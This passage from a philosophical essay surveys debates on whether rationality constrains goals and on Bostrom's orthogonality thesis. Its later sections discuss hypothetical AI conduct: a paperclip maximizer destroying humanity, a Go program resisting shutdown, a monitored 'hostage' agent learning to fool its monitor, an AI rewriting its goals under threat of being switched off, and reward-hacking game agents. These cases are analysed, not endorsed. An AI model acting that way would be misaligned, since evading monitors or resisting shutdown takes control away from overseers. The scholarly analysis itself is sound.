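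Parfit calls the man irrational because he prefers the worse of two pains for no reason. Choosing the worse pain as a penance, or to toughen oneself, might be defensible, but the fact that it will be on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer agony. Parfit finds the same fault in a man who cares equally about everything in the next 12 months and half as much about everything later. This man would choose three weeks of pain in 13 months over two weeks of pain in 11 months, because half of three is less than two. Parfit thinks it may be defensible to care gradually less about pains that are further away, as many people do, but a sudden drop at 12 months is harder to defend because the cutoff is arbitrary.

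In *Examples of Irrational Desires* (2007), a blog post, the philosopher Richard Chappell diagnoses the Tuesday case similarly. He says that the preference fails to treat like cases alike, and that a more coherent set of desires would treat Tuesdays like other days. This is a stronger kind of coherence than decision theorists require. Suppose that on Monday the man ranks future courses of events by the function

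U = −Σ w(d)p(d),

where p(d) is the amount of pain on day d, and the weight w(d) is 0 for Tuesdays and 1 for other days. Agony of 100 units on Tuesday then scores 0, and a pain of 1 unit on Wednesday scores −1. If he maximises the expected value of U, his preferences on Monday are complete and transitive, and they meet the other two conditions for expected utility as well. To criticise them, Chappell needs a further principle about which cases are alike. The man treats Tuesday's pain and Wednesday's as different, much as most people treat their own pain and a stranger's as different.

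His preferences conflict over time. On Monday he would pay a pound to move his operation from Wednesday to Tuesday. As the operation began on Tuesday, he would pay another pound to move it back to Wednesday. He would end up with his original appointment and two pounds less. But anyone whose tastes change predictably can lose money this way, so the loss does not show that the mistake is his indifference rather than the change.

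### Street's defence and Chappell's reply

Sharon Street defended the man in "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009). She holds that reasons depend on an agent's own attitudes, and argues that the man seems much less irrational once we imagine him in detail. Chappell's reply, "Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009), describes the two ways Street reads the case.

On one reading, the man's preferences change at midnight. On other days he plots to make his Tuesday self suffer, and on Tuesday he tries to undo the plot. He then looks more like two people with conflicting preferences sharing a body than like one irrational person.

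On the other reading, he is indifferent to Tuesday's pain even while he feels it. Street calls this character Indy and supposes that some odd evolutionary history makes him detached from pain every Tuesday, as a Buddhist monk might be from the heat of burning coals. If pain doesn't distress him on Tuesdays, it makes sense for him to have his operations then.

Chappell objects that Indy may not care about Tuesdays as such. If someone locked Indy in a dungeon with no calendar, he could notice that pain had stopped bothering him and infer that it was Tuesday. So his preference may depend on how the pain feels, not on the date. Chappell imagines a third character whose psychology is the same all week and who discounts pain because it will fall on a Tuesday. If this man mistook a Tuesday for a Wednesday, he would find the pain as terrible as ever.

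Chappell separates the cases by giving Indy a choice. A machine will cause him either moderate suffering on Wednesday or intense suffering on Tuesday while making him believe it is Wednesday. If Indy chooses the moderate suffering, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses the intense suffering, he no longer seems reasonable.

This is a good objection to using Indy to defend Parfit's man, but it doesn't refute Street's theory of reasons. Chappell relies on the intuition that the third character is irrational, and a Humean can answer that this character is only very unlike us.

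A philosopher who derives all reasons from desires could also criticise Parfit's man without appealing to what is worth wanting. *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring* (Shemmer, 2020) discusses David Sobel's proposal that if you will later have a reason to get something, you have a reason now to help yourself get it. On this proposal, the man has a reason on Monday to prevent the pain because he will have a reason on Tuesday to stop it.

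Shemmer rejects Sobel's principle. Suppose that a scholar will one day lose all her intellectual interests and live only to get rich. The principle implies that she should start working towards that wealth now, even if such a life does not attract her at all. Sobel defends the principle by saying that following it serves a person's concerns, but this assumes that future concerns already count, which is the point in dispute. Shemmer thinks that whether future reasons matter now depends on how far a person is justified in keeping her attitudes to the future stable.

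### An emperor who treats like cases alike

Even if Sobel is right, his principle protects only an agent's own future self. In "Morality as Consistency in Living", a 1999 paper about the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, Allan Gibbard described an ideally coherent character who wants only to make other people suffer as much as possible. Gibbard named him Caligula, after the Roman emperor.

The complaint about arbitrary lines does not apply to this Caligula, because he counts everyone else's suffering equally, no matter when it happens or how far away they live. His preferences are the exact reverse of those of an altruist who wants only to minimise the suffering of others. If a utility function u represents the altruist's preferences, −u represents Caligula's, and reversing preferences never violates any of the four conditions for expected utility. Caligula's desires are also as general and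 unified as the altruist's. Parfit wrote in 1984 that having no concern for others is deplorable but may not be irrational, though he left open whether reason requires such concern.

Street accepts that a coherent Caligula would have reason to torture people. Other people would still have reasons of their own to stop him.

A philosopher who thinks reasons come from what is worth achieving will disagree with her. Parfit (2001), in *Rationality and Reasons*, points out that such value-based theories partly agree with desire-based ones. Most of what people want is in some way worth having, so on both kinds of theory they usually have some reason to pursue it. But the theories often disagree about what people have most reason to do, and they disagree most deeply about reasons for having desires. On a value-based theory, the pain of Caligula's victims gives him no reason to want it and a strong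 reason not to.

Caligula cannot plead ignorance either, because he knows exactly how much his victims suffer. Ignorance could matter because Parfit holds that whether an act is rational depends on what the agent believes. For example, a hotel guest who wrongly believes that the building is on fire may be rational to jump into the canal, although he has no reason to.

This verdict will not persuade a Humean, who denies that there are reasons of this kind. A more ambitious strategy, called constitutivism, would show that by acting at all, Caligula accepts a rule that he breaks. *Shmagency revisited* (Enoch, 2011) describes constitutivism as the hope of grounding norms in standards or aims that are constitutive of action, meaning that nothing would count as an action without them.

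### From acting to morality

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth gave an argument of this type in *Reason and Morality* (1978). In outline, it runs:

1. Anyone who acts for a purpose regards that purpose as good.
2. Nobody can pursue purposes without some freedom and well-being, so every agent must regard her own freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
3. She must therefore claim a right to them, which means holding that others ought not to take them away. (This is the weakest step.)
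4. Her ground for claiming the right is simply that she is an agent with purposes.
5. All other agents have the same ground for the same right.
6. So she contradicts herself unless she accepts that every agent has a right to freedom and well-being.

Caligula can accept the first two steps, since he could not torture anyone from prison. But he can value his freedom and fight for it without thinking that anyone who took it would be doing wrong. A chess player likewise needs her queen and will defend it without thinking that her opponent ought to leave it alone.

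Gewirth answered that an agent who denies that others ought not to interfere must accept that they may, and so must accept losing what she regards as necessary. But someone who makes no moral judgements need not say either that others may interfere or that they may not. He can just try to stop them. If the "ought" in the third step means only that non-interference would serve the agent's purposes, the later steps show only that every agent could say the same about her own purposes, not that she has to respect anyone else's. Deryck Beyleveld defended Gewirth against dozens of objections in a 1991 book, but most philosophers remain unconvinced.

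Korsgaard starts from what makes a movement somebody's action, and not just something that happens in her, like a twitch. Her argument, from *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) and *Self-Constitution* (2009), can be put as follows:

1. Human beings cannot avoid choosing and acting.
2. A movement is a person's action only if it comes from her as a whole, and not merely from some impulse in her.
3. To act as a whole, she must govern her impulses by a principle.
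4. The principle must cover all relevantly similar cases, because if she made an exception for each new impulse, the impulses would be in charge.
5. The principle must also rest on reasons that all rational agents can share. (This is the weakest step.)
6. So anyone who acts is committed to principles that all rational agents can share, and these are the principles of morality.

Korsgaard calls this process of unifying oneself self-constitution. The first four steps plausibly explain how a person with a settled will differs from one who always acts on the latest whim. But Caligula also has a settled will. His principle, "Cause as much suffering as possible", covers every case, and he can use it to resist a passing urge to show mercy.

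In *The Sources of Normativity*, Korsgaard recognised that more was needed, because an egoist can follow a law that covers the whole of his own life, whereas the moral law covers all rational beings. She tried to get from the first law to the second by arguing that reasons are public. If a stranger calls out to you to stop, you normally treat the call as a reason to stop, not just as noise. Caligula, however, has to understand that his victim has a reason to want the torture to end, since he takes the victim's pleas as a sign that he is succeeding, and he can understand this without having that reason himself.

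### What moral judgements add

Caligula might seem more open to the charge of irrationality if he judged that torture was wrong. Motivational internalism is the view that moral judgement and motivation are necessarily connected. On a strong version, anyone who sincerely judges that an act is wrong is motivated, at least a little, not to do it. A weaker version says that such a person is either motivated or practically irrational, which allows for a depressed man who judges that he ought to visit a sick friend but feels no inclination to go.

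On the strong version of internalism, a mind that knew which acts people call wrong but was entirely unmoved would not have judged those acts wrong. Neither version implies that any particular agent will make moral judgements, so Caligula satisfies both by never judging that torture is wrong. Internalism limits what rational agents can want only if we add that every rational agent would arrive at certain moral judgements.

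Some internalists deny that reason leads anyone to such judgements. *The Ethics of Agency* (Smith 2025) describes the emotivists of the 1930s, who took "that is wrong" to express an emotion, as "Boo!" does. On this view, a basic moral judgement expresses a final desire, which makes its link with motivation easy to explain. But if two people's final desires differ, argument about the facts cannot settle their dispute, and they can only oppose each other or use non-rational persuasion. After the Second World War, many philosophers found this account of the disagreement between the Allies and the Nazis impossible to believe.

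Smith tried to reconcile internalism with objective morality in *The Moral Problem* (1994). Smith (2024) explains in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* that the earlier book's title refers to three claims that seem inconsistent: morality is objective, moral judgement is necessarily connected with motivation, and Hume was right that people act from desires combined with beliefs about means. If a moral judgement is a belief about an objective fact, and beliefs cannot motivate without a separate desire, it is unclear why making the judgement would ensure any motivation.

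Smith's solution was to treat the judgement as a belief about what one would want if one's desires were immune to reasoned criticism. Someone who believes that she would then want to keep her promise, but does not want to keep it, has attitudes that fit together badly. A coherent agent's desires will therefore follow her beliefs about what is desirable.

### Would ideal reasoners want the same things?

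For these judgements to be objective, the desires that survive criticism must not vary from one person to the next. The argument in *The Moral Problem* can be reconstructed as follows:

1. People have reasons to do what they would want done if their beliefs and desires were immune to reasoned criticism.
2. Moral reasons apply to people whatever they happen to want.
3. So there are moral reasons only if all possible agents who are immune to such criticism would share certain desires.
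4. The desires of coherent agents follow their beliefs about what is desirable.
5. With enough information and argument, ideal reasoners would come to agree about what is desirable. (This is the weakest step.)
6. So they would share certain desires, and there are moral reasons.

The third step has to cover all possible agents, not only actual ones. If everyone alive wanted only to maximize pleasure in the world, they would all agree, but by accident. In another possible world everyone might agree on something else, and the moral facts would then differ between the two worlds.

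Smith now thinks the argument failed, and illustrates the problem with two excellent philosophers called Shinger and Shcanlon. Each has studied the other's premises, found reasons to reject them that satisfy him, and made all his own views consistent. Shinger has become a utilitarian, while Shcanlon thinks morality consists of principles people could agree on. If ideal reasoners all agree, at most one of the two can be an ideal reasoner, but it is hard to say which. We cannot pick the one whose premises are true, because the argument was supposed to derive the truth about what is desirable from what ideal reasoners agree on.

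In 1994 Smith suggested that people who stayed outside the agreement would be guilty of group-think or intellectual arrogance. He now accepts that he could not define these faults without already assuming which desires were right. If morality requires all ideal reasoners to agree, and nothing ensures that they will, there may be no moral reasons.

### Help, but do not interfere

Smith's newer argument does not rely on anyone's moral opinions. It begins from the idea that some kinds of thing come with their own standard of success. A parasite, for instance, is good of its kind if it gets its nourishment from its host at the host's expense. An agent has the capacity to learn about the world and to satisfy its desires, so Smith thinks that it is a better agent if it has and uses these capacities more robustly, that is, across a wider range of circumstances. Smith, in *Are There Reasons to Act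 Morally?*, a lecture from 2018, develops the idea in roughly these steps:

1. An ideal agent has and exercises, as robustly as possible, the capacities to know the world, whatever it is like, and to satisfy its desires, whatever they are.
2. Some desires would interfere with these capacities, so an ideal agent must have a strong final desire not to interfere with them.
3. Its later capacities depend on what it does now, so it must also want to help its later self and not to interfere with it.
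4. Agents depend on one another much as a later self depends on an earlier one, so an ideal agent must want to help all agents and not to interfere with any of them. (This is the weakest step.)
5. So every agent has a reason to help others and not to interfere with them, whatever else it wants.

Smith illustrates the second step with an agent who wants to believe that grass is red. Where grass is green, the agent cannot both satisfy this desire and know the color of grass. If it has a stronger desire not to interfere with its own knowledge, it will leave the first desire unsatisfied, and the conflict disappears.

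The fourth step extends this reasoning to other people. An agent is vulnerable if its neighbors merely happen to leave it alone, because they might easily have wanted to interfere. It is safer if its neighbors are ideal agents too, because even if they lost the desire to leave it alone, they would recognise a reason to do so and could use self-control to act on it. Smith concludes that ideal agents with social desires must live among other ideal agents.

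But an agent's security depends on how its neighbors treat it, not on how it treats them. Caligula would be safest among people who helped everyone and never interfered, while he did the opposite. Smith rules this out by making ideal neighbors part of the definition of an ideal agent, but the comparison with parasites gives little support for this. A parasite needs a healthy host to thrive, but it does not need other parasites to be thriving too. The analogy with later selves has the same weakness, because I protect my own capacities when I protect my later self's, but not when I protect a stranger's.

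Smith's 2024 version of the argument is more cautious. He compares theories by how little they assume and by how robustly an ideal agent would do what it has most reason to do. A Humean has to assume that the ideal agent's neighbors happen to have compatible desires, that it can dominate them, or that they cannot reach it. Smith thinks his own theory does better because it gives every agent a reason not to interfere. He claims only to have shown that it beats the Humean theory, and leaves arguing that it is the best theory for another occasion. A Humean can still ask why robustness should decide what reasons there are, since an agent's benefiting from others having a reason to leave it alone is no evidence that they have one.

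Even if Smith is right, rational agents may want very different things. In 1994 he expected ideal agents to agree about all final desires that provide reasons. He now expects them to share only the desires to help and not to interfere. Caligula would still be failing in reason if he lacked these two desires. Everything else, such as which flavor of ice cream to eat, would depend on what each agent happens to want. The argument also leaves the strength of the two shared desires vague, and Smith thinks people will need social rules to make them more precise.

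### Why be an agent?

David Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, raises an objection to constitutivist theories in general. He grants that such a theory may be right about what agency involves, but asks why anybody should be an agent. Suppose Korsgaard is right that nothing counts as an action unless it aims at self-constitution. Enoch imagines someone who does not mind if his movements are not actions. They can be "shmactions", which are very similar but lack that aim, and he can be a "shmagent", a being very like an agent but without the feature from which the theory derives its norms. A shmagent could still want things, make plans and carry them out. He would lack only the aim of self-constitution, which he never cared about, and the label "agent".

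Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, explains the objection with Enoch's comparison to chess. Someone is playing chess only if she is trying to checkmate her opponent, and this aim makes some moves correct and others incorrect. But if the building is about to collapse, she should leave, even if the correct move is to advance her rook. The rules of chess give her a reason to advance the rook only if she has a reason to play chess. Enoch says that the norms of agency likewise give someone reasons only if she has a reason to be an agent, and that the nature of agency cannot supply that reason.

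Some constitutivists reply that people can stop playing chess but cannot stop being agents. According to Korsgaard and Paul Katsafanas, even trying to avoid action is an action. Silverstein, also a constitutivist, is unconvinced because anyone can escape agency for a while by falling asleep. Having to act to escape agency does not make it inescapable, just as having to do something in an office to leave it does not make the office a prison. Enoch adds that being unable to escape something does not give it authority. A man who has fallen off a cliff cannot stop falling, for example, but it makes little sense to ask whether he ought to be falling.

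David Velleman has a better reply. An agent who asks whether to remain one is asking an ordinary question, such as whether to have a general anesthetic or throw herself on a grenade to save her comrades. She can answer it by the norms of agency, and sometimes the answer is that she should stop being an agent. A shmagent, which is not an agent, cannot ask for a reason to act, because asking for one is part of practical reasoning, which on Velleman's view only agents do. Silverstein develops this reply, arguing that questions about what one has reason to do make sense only from an agent's point of view.

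In *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, Hille Paakkunainen denies that constitutivists need to find a reason to be an agent. The nature of agency might give agents reasons even if they had no further reason to be agents. Parenthood may work similarly, since a man who had no good reason to become a father still has reasons to feed his child.

These replies may be enough to defend constitutivism as a theory of what agents have reason to do, but a shmagent need not ask for a reason. A shmagent version of Caligula would have accurate beliefs, consistent desires and skill at finding victims, but lack whatever feature the constitutivist thinks turns behavior into action. Velleman and Silverstein can say that he is not engaged in practical reasoning, and therefore isn't rational by their standard, but he would torture people just as effectively. If such a being is possible,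 a proof that all agents are committed to morality does not cover all possible minds that pursue goals.

How many possible minds escape in this way depends on what a theory requires of an agent. Velleman thinks that action aims at making oneself intelligible, but a creature could presumably hunt well without any interest in understanding itself. Smith's definition is much less demanding. It counts anything whose behavior we must explain by its desires and its beliefs about means as an agent, including magpies and great white sharks, so it is hard to imagine a goal-directed mind that it would exclude.

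However, Smith derives the desires to help and not to interfere from the definition of an *ideal* agent, and Caligula can be an agent without being an ideal one. If Caligula asks why he should come closer to the ideal, Smith can answer that doing so would make him better at learning about the world and satisfying his desires. That gives him a good reason to improve his own capacities, but no reason he cares about to spare his victims, unless sparing them would also make him more secure.

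## Is the orthogonality thesis about possible minds or rational minds?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about intelligence, by which he means roughly instrumental rationality, or skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. Caligula can have plenty of this skill even if Smith is right that having no desire to help anyone is a failure of reason. Smith's view would imply that no perfectly rational agent could share Caligula's goals, but that would not refute the thesis, because an agent can be highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense without being perfectly rational in Smith's.

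Bostrom avoided the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it in a "normatively thicker" sense. Parfit, for example, calls it irrational to have Future-Tuesday-Indifference (never caring about pain or pleasure on a future Tuesday). Bostrom takes no side on this. His argument requires only that a man with this attitude could still be a superb planner. He also allows that every fully rational agent might understand objective moral facts, and that it might be impossible to understand them fully without acting on them. Even so, an agent might have flawless instrumental rationality but lack some other faculty that full rationality requires. Bostrom wants to predict what different systems would do, and a machine that fails a philosopher's standard of rationality could still be very powerful.

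The thesis is therefore about logically possible minds, including those that are irrational in Parfit's sense. Bostrom adds in a footnote that it might still be hard in practice to give a superintelligent machine any particular goal. He also allows a few exceptions, since a very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

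Smith's theory comes closest to conflicting with the thesis, because he defines an ideal agent by its capacities to know the world and satisfy its desires, which are much like what Bostrom calls intelligence. But Smith's ideal agent also has to live among other ideal agents, and Caligula could have both capacities to a very high degree without meeting that condition.

The word "intelligence" also evaluates behavior as well as describing it, as Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) point out in *Unsocial Intelligence*. Someone who hears it as praise may feel that nothing intelligent could devote itself to making paperclips. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, repeats an online commentator's question about how good a chess computer would have to be at chess before it started feeding the hungry. He thinks "efficiency" would be a better term.

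### If Hume was wrong about motivation

If Hume was right that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, a superintelligence could learn every moral truth without acquiring a new goal. Bostrom describes three ways the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong:

- The agent might have standing desires strong enough to override whatever motivation its beliefs supplied.
- High intelligence might not lead an agent to form the beliefs that motivate.
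- Someone might build a highly intelligent system so alien that it had nothing like beliefs or desires, and make it pursue any goal.

The philosopher John Danaher examined these replies in a blog post, *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012). He put the objection they are meant to answer roughly as follows:

1. The more intelligent an agent is, the more accurate its beliefs are, including its moral beliefs.
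2. An agent with accurate moral beliefs is motivated to act on them.
3. Accurate moral beliefs forbid some goals.
4. So the more intelligent an agent is, the more likely it is that something will prevent it from having certain final goals.

Danaher doubts that a standing desire could always override a moral belief, because he expects any moral belief that motivates at all to motivate very strongly. But many people sincerely believe they ought to give up gambling and still gamble. He also thinks that skill in choosing means must include the ability to form accurate beliefs. This is true of beliefs that affect the agent's plans. A paperclip maximizer would need to know what people consider wrong to predict when they will resist, but it could plan just as well without knowing whether they are right. Danaher's complaint about the third reply is fair, because Bostrom says the alien system would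 save the thesis if someone could make it pursue any given goal, which is more or less what the thesis claims.

Danaher also accuses Bostrom of a "dubious definitional game" for answering Parfit with a definition of intelligence. In his view, if Parfit's example works at all, it works because a very good planner could not stay indifferent to what happens to it on future Tuesdays. Bostrom can use "intelligence" to mean planning skill, but that definition doesn't show that such skill can exist without sensitivity to other reasons. If it can't, the thesis is false even as Bostrom words it. Danaher does not claim to show that it can't, and his numbered argument concludes only that some goals become less likely as intelligence rises.

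### From imaginary agents to buildable ones

Armstrong argues that high intelligence and strange goals can go together. He sets aside the dispute over moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts, because he wants to know which goals people could put into a machine. He thinks the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent cannot have just any level of intelligence if its goal is to be much less efficient, or to prove a mathematical statement defined by reference to a smarter version of itself. It also cannot function if its goal takes five planets' worth of material to describe, or twenty years to consult. He therefore defends a restricted thesis, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is not too complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. This thesis allows impossible goals, since an agent can try to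 disprove modus ponens even though it will fail.

Armstrong first considers agents that exist only in theory. AIXI, the uncomputable agent that maximizes reward, works equally well whatever the reward is for. This shows that an ideal maximizer can have any reward rule, which is not quite the same as having any goal. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, describes a machine that is rewarded when a camera shows it a big pile of paperclips, and that learns to stare at photographs of them. Armstrong avoids this problem in another example, where a computer outside the universe can predict the results of any action and advises an obedient agent inside the universe that has its own goal. The thesis is very secure for agents free of physical limits.

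The second step is about agents that could exist in the actual universe, whether or not anyone could build them:

1. Imagine a being like AIXI, with unlimited resources and some goal G.
2. Ask it to design the machine that would best achieve G in our universe.
3. If it succeeds, that machine is physically possible, even though its designer is not.
4. So a highly intelligent physical agent with goal G can exist.

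The argument assumes that the designer would succeed. A perfect mathematician could not find an even prime number greater than 2, and a perfect designer could not design an efficient machine with goal G if there were no such machine to be found. Armstrong replies by spelling out what someone who denies the thesis must accept. There would have to be a goal G such that:

- no efficient algorithm with goal G can exist in the real world;
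- a being with unlimited intelligence and resources would fail to design one;
- a determined human society would also fail, even with a million years and vast resources;
- a well-resourced human society that badly wanted to achieve G could not do so itself;
- no alien society could either;
- no pattern of rewards could train an efficient agent to pursue G;
- no evolutionary pressure could produce one.

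Armstrong accepts that the later claims follow from the first and only illustrate how strong it is, so the list is not seven separate pieces of evidence. The claim about human societies is the easiest to compare with experience, and it looks false, because people have organized themselves to pursue a huge variety of goals.

Armstrong makes a better argument for physical possibility when he discusses human-level machines. Anyone who could build a superintelligent agent with a separate utility function could replace that function without changing the agent's planning skill. So if one such agent is physically possible, so are agents with any other goal that the same machinery can represent. This argument still assumes that one such agent is possible, but that is much weaker than assuming that every goal has an efficient machine to pursue it.

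The third step is about agents that people could build, so Armstrong has to consider designs in which goals are not separate from everything else. For human-level AI, he suggests copying the goals of actual people, who have included saints, serial killers and conceptual artists. He also suggests building a gunman and a hostage into one program. The gunman would be a simple monitor that checked progress towards G and punished or erased the hostage if there was none. The hostage would be a capable agent that cared only about surviving, but the program as a whole would pursue G.

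That part might also learn to fool the monitor, which becomes a serious problem with superhuman machines. Armstrong's most interesting suggestion for these machines is an oracle, an AI that only answers questions accurately. A human-level agent with goal G could ask the oracle what each of its options would lead to, and choose the best. If no superintelligence could have goal G, then nobody could build an oracle that would serve such an agent. Someone who thinks intelligence brings morality may accept this, and say that a superintelligent oracle would refuse to help a poisoner. But they would then have to explain why predicting the effects of a poison should require caring about the victims.

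Armstrong distinguishes two ways the thesis could fail for superintelligences that people build. They might all end up with one of a small set of goals, or there might be large categories of goals that none of them could have. He makes a good case against the first. Designers with a goal of their own would do everything they could to keep the machine's goal from drifting away from it, and the first outcome would require all of them to fail. He admits that this argument is weaker against the second, and that he has not proved the thesis for buildable agents. For such agents, he defends only the claim that high intelligence constrains final goals extremely little.

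Readers may take the orthogonality thesis to mean that a highly intelligent agent is about as likely to have one goal as any other. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes Bostrom and Armstrong for wording that encourages this mistake. In a small poll there, 14 of 16 people took the thesis to imply that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one. With different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is theoretically possible. Bostrom's and Armstrong's arguments support only the claim about possibility, because a claim about likelihood needs a measure over minds and neither of them supplies one. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives a more careful version of the thesis, that making an AI very capable does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal.

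### Would a superintelligence see through its own goals?

Another post on the forum, *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, argues that a superintelligence would give up pointless ends. Its writer is about 85% confident in moral realism. If moral realism is true, the post argues, a mind vastly smarter than any human should discover that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, much as it would discover mathematical truths. If it is also fully rational, it will then pursue pleasure. The post grants that we can imagine a brilliant mind that is wrong only about evolution, but says we would not expect a real superintelligence to be a creationist. It also quotes Aaronson, who finds it possible but far from obvious that a machine could master moral philosophy in order to deceive people and never use it to question its own goal.

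One commenter answered that a mind can weigh evidence very well and avoid incoherence without responding correctly to the reasons there are. He compared the possible sets of beliefs to a spider's web with many centers, each fully coherent. Reasoning moves a mind towards the nearest center, and nothing marks one center as the true one, so most starting points may never lead there. The writer replied that reasoning can reveal new truths as well as make existing beliefs more coherent. That may be so, but the reply succeeds only if this is true of every highly intelligent mind, including those that don't begin with anything like human intuitions. Another commenter called it circular to assume that a sufficiently intelligent agent must be rational in Parfit's sense, since the argument is supposed to show this.

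The writer gives the thesis about a 50% chance of being true, but a third commenter noticed that nothing in the post rules out an intelligent paperclip maximizer, since the writer admits that we can imagine one. The comparison with creationism is about what to expect from a superintelligence that somebody builds. If the argument works, it shows that some combinations of intelligence and goals are unlikely, which is compatible with what Bostrom wrote.

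### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the thesis for instrumental intelligence but object to its use in the standard argument that AI threatens human survival. They reconstruct that argument from two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goal. In their view, the first premise is plausible only for general intelligence, meaning the whole range of human abilities, including reflecting on one's goals. The second is plausible only for instrumental intelligence. If so, the two premises use "intelligence" in different senses, and the conclusion does not follow.

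Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with a greatly improved program for playing the board game Go. People who worry about AI imagine the program realizing that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it would win more often if it killed everybody, but not that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can think beyond the board should stop short of that last realization. An adult playing chess with a small child, for example, can step back from the game and decide to let the child win.

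But that adult already cares about the child. Thinking beyond the board reminded her of another goal, and a program whose only goal was to win would have no other goal to consider. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues similarly. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, and might sometimes do so. But it would have to judge any new goal by its present one, because it has no other standard for comparing goals. A paperclip maximizer considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead will ask which choice leads to more paperclips, and will usually keep its goal. On this account, instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises.

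People sometimes revise what look like final goals. Häggström suggests they do so because they don't know clearly what their final goals are, if they have any. This suggestion is speculative, and he concedes that part of his reply is circular. When a biologist asked him why a paperclip maximizer could not come to see that another goal was worthier, he answered that its goal would then never have been to maximize paperclips. That answer assumes that a superintelligence can have a fixed final goal, which his opponents doubt.

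Häggström also says that for him to be wrong, there would have to be objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent would have to be able to learn them, and learning them would have to compel it to act accordingly. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. It covers every sufficiently intelligent mind, so if it were true, it would contradict the orthogonality thesis. Häggström is skeptical of it but does not rule it out. He credits Armstrong with identifying intermediate possibilities, in which the goals of superintelligent agents settle into one of several stable states, depending on the goal their designers first chose.

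### Knowing what is right and wanting to do it

Philosophers' views may make the Tall Order seem less demanding. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards motivational internalism, which ties moral judgement to motivation. Dung assumes for the sake of argument that the strong version of internalism is true.

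Even then, he argues, a superintelligence could say that killing is wrong, write excellent papers on ethics, and turn everyone into paperclips without hesitating. Internalists would say that it was not sincerely judging killing to be wrong, but they would not say that such a machine is impossible, because their theory is about when someone counts as making a moral judgement, not about what intelligence causes. Dung remarks that this is "not comforting". The third condition of the Tall Order requires showing that high intelligence guarantees sincere moral judgement, and internalism gives no reason to think it does.

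Dung thinks that to undermine the thesis, one would have to show that an agent needs certain final goals to have or learn certain abilities. Current training methods suggest otherwise. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to increase a numerical reward that its designers choose, and it can become very good at this even if the reward is silly. Some programs have learned to collect points in a video game by moving in circles forever instead of playing as intended. Dung leaves open whether almost any reward could also produce the wide range of abilities that a superintelligence would have. If only some rewards could, that would limit the goals of superintelligences trained this way, but not the goals of other possible minds.

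### Agents with a reason to change their goals

Häggström gives his own example of an agent whose intelligence leads it to give up its final goal. A more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems captures a paperclip maximizer and can read its code. It threatens to destroy the maximizer and every paperclip it comes across unless the maximizer changes its goal to ecosystem preservation. If the maximizer obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximizer works out that obeying will lead to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal.

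*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) develops the idea without blackmail. In its example, a paperclip maximizer realizes that its programmers will probably switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would expect it to break the promise once it was strong enough. It therefore rewrites its utility function to give their wishes as much weight as paperclips, and makes the code easy to read so they can check. The change makes sense only if the agent cares how others will treat it, if those others can see at least part of its utility function, and if it expects the change to serve its old goal.

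How far such changes go depends on how much competition the agent faces. An agent much more powerful than everyone else doesn't need to please anyone, so it can keep its goal. One with a few strong rivals will probably make some concessions. If many equally matched agents compete, they might all end up with nearly the same goal even if they began with different ones, because those that kept more of their original goals would not survive.

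Miller and colleagues say their title applies only to a strong version of the thesis, on which any level of intelligence can go with any goal in any environment. The weak version requires only that each combination be possible in some environment. Their examples do not affect the weak version, and Armstrong's restricted thesis requires nothing stronger. A superintelligent paperclip maximizer without rivals is still possible. They describe instrumentally rational agents whose goals others can observe, and under heavy competition these agents would be unlikely to keep goals that others found threatening.

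### Goals that a machine has to learn

Petersen thinks there is a fair chance that superintelligence would bring ethical behavior with it. He starts from the difficulty of stating a goal exactly. Even "maximize paperclips" leaves open whether a paperclip still counts if it is too small to hold paper, or if there is no paper left to hold. Programmers could not settle every such question in advance. His argument then runs roughly as follows:

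1. A superintelligence with a complex final goal has to work out for itself what that goal is.
2. It can do this only by looking for the interpretation that best fits everything else it believes and wants.
3. Its plans have to fit with those of its future selves, so that they all pursue one goal.
4. For software that can copy itself, there is no sharp line between a future self and a descendant, or between an earlier self and the people who designed it.
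5. So it will interpret its goal in the light of what its designers wanted, and then of what other people want, since no sharp line separates them from the designers either.
6. To form one's own goals by reconciling everybody's goals is more or less to reason ethically.

The early steps are plausible, and they give some reason to expect a machine to make paperclips that people can use. The fifth step is a much stronger claim. Biologists understand that natural selection shaped human desires by favoring whatever led to more descendants, but they do not conclude that they ought to have as many children as possible. A machine could likewise understand exactly what its designers wanted and use that knowledge only to predict their behavior. Gibbard's example of a coherent Caligula is why Petersen does not rely on coherence alone, but a Caligula who has learned everyone's goals can still aim to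 frustrate them.

Petersen gives his conclusion a probability of only about 30%. His argument covers minds that have to learn complex goals, and excludes superintelligences whose goals are simple enough to write down in full. Armstrong's unlimited designer could write out even a complex and cruel goal in every detail, so the argument is about a limit on what people can build, not on what is physically possible. It would contradict the orthogonality thesis for most goals if every superintelligence with a complex goal had to learn it in the way Petersen describes.

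### Intelligence that grew up with values

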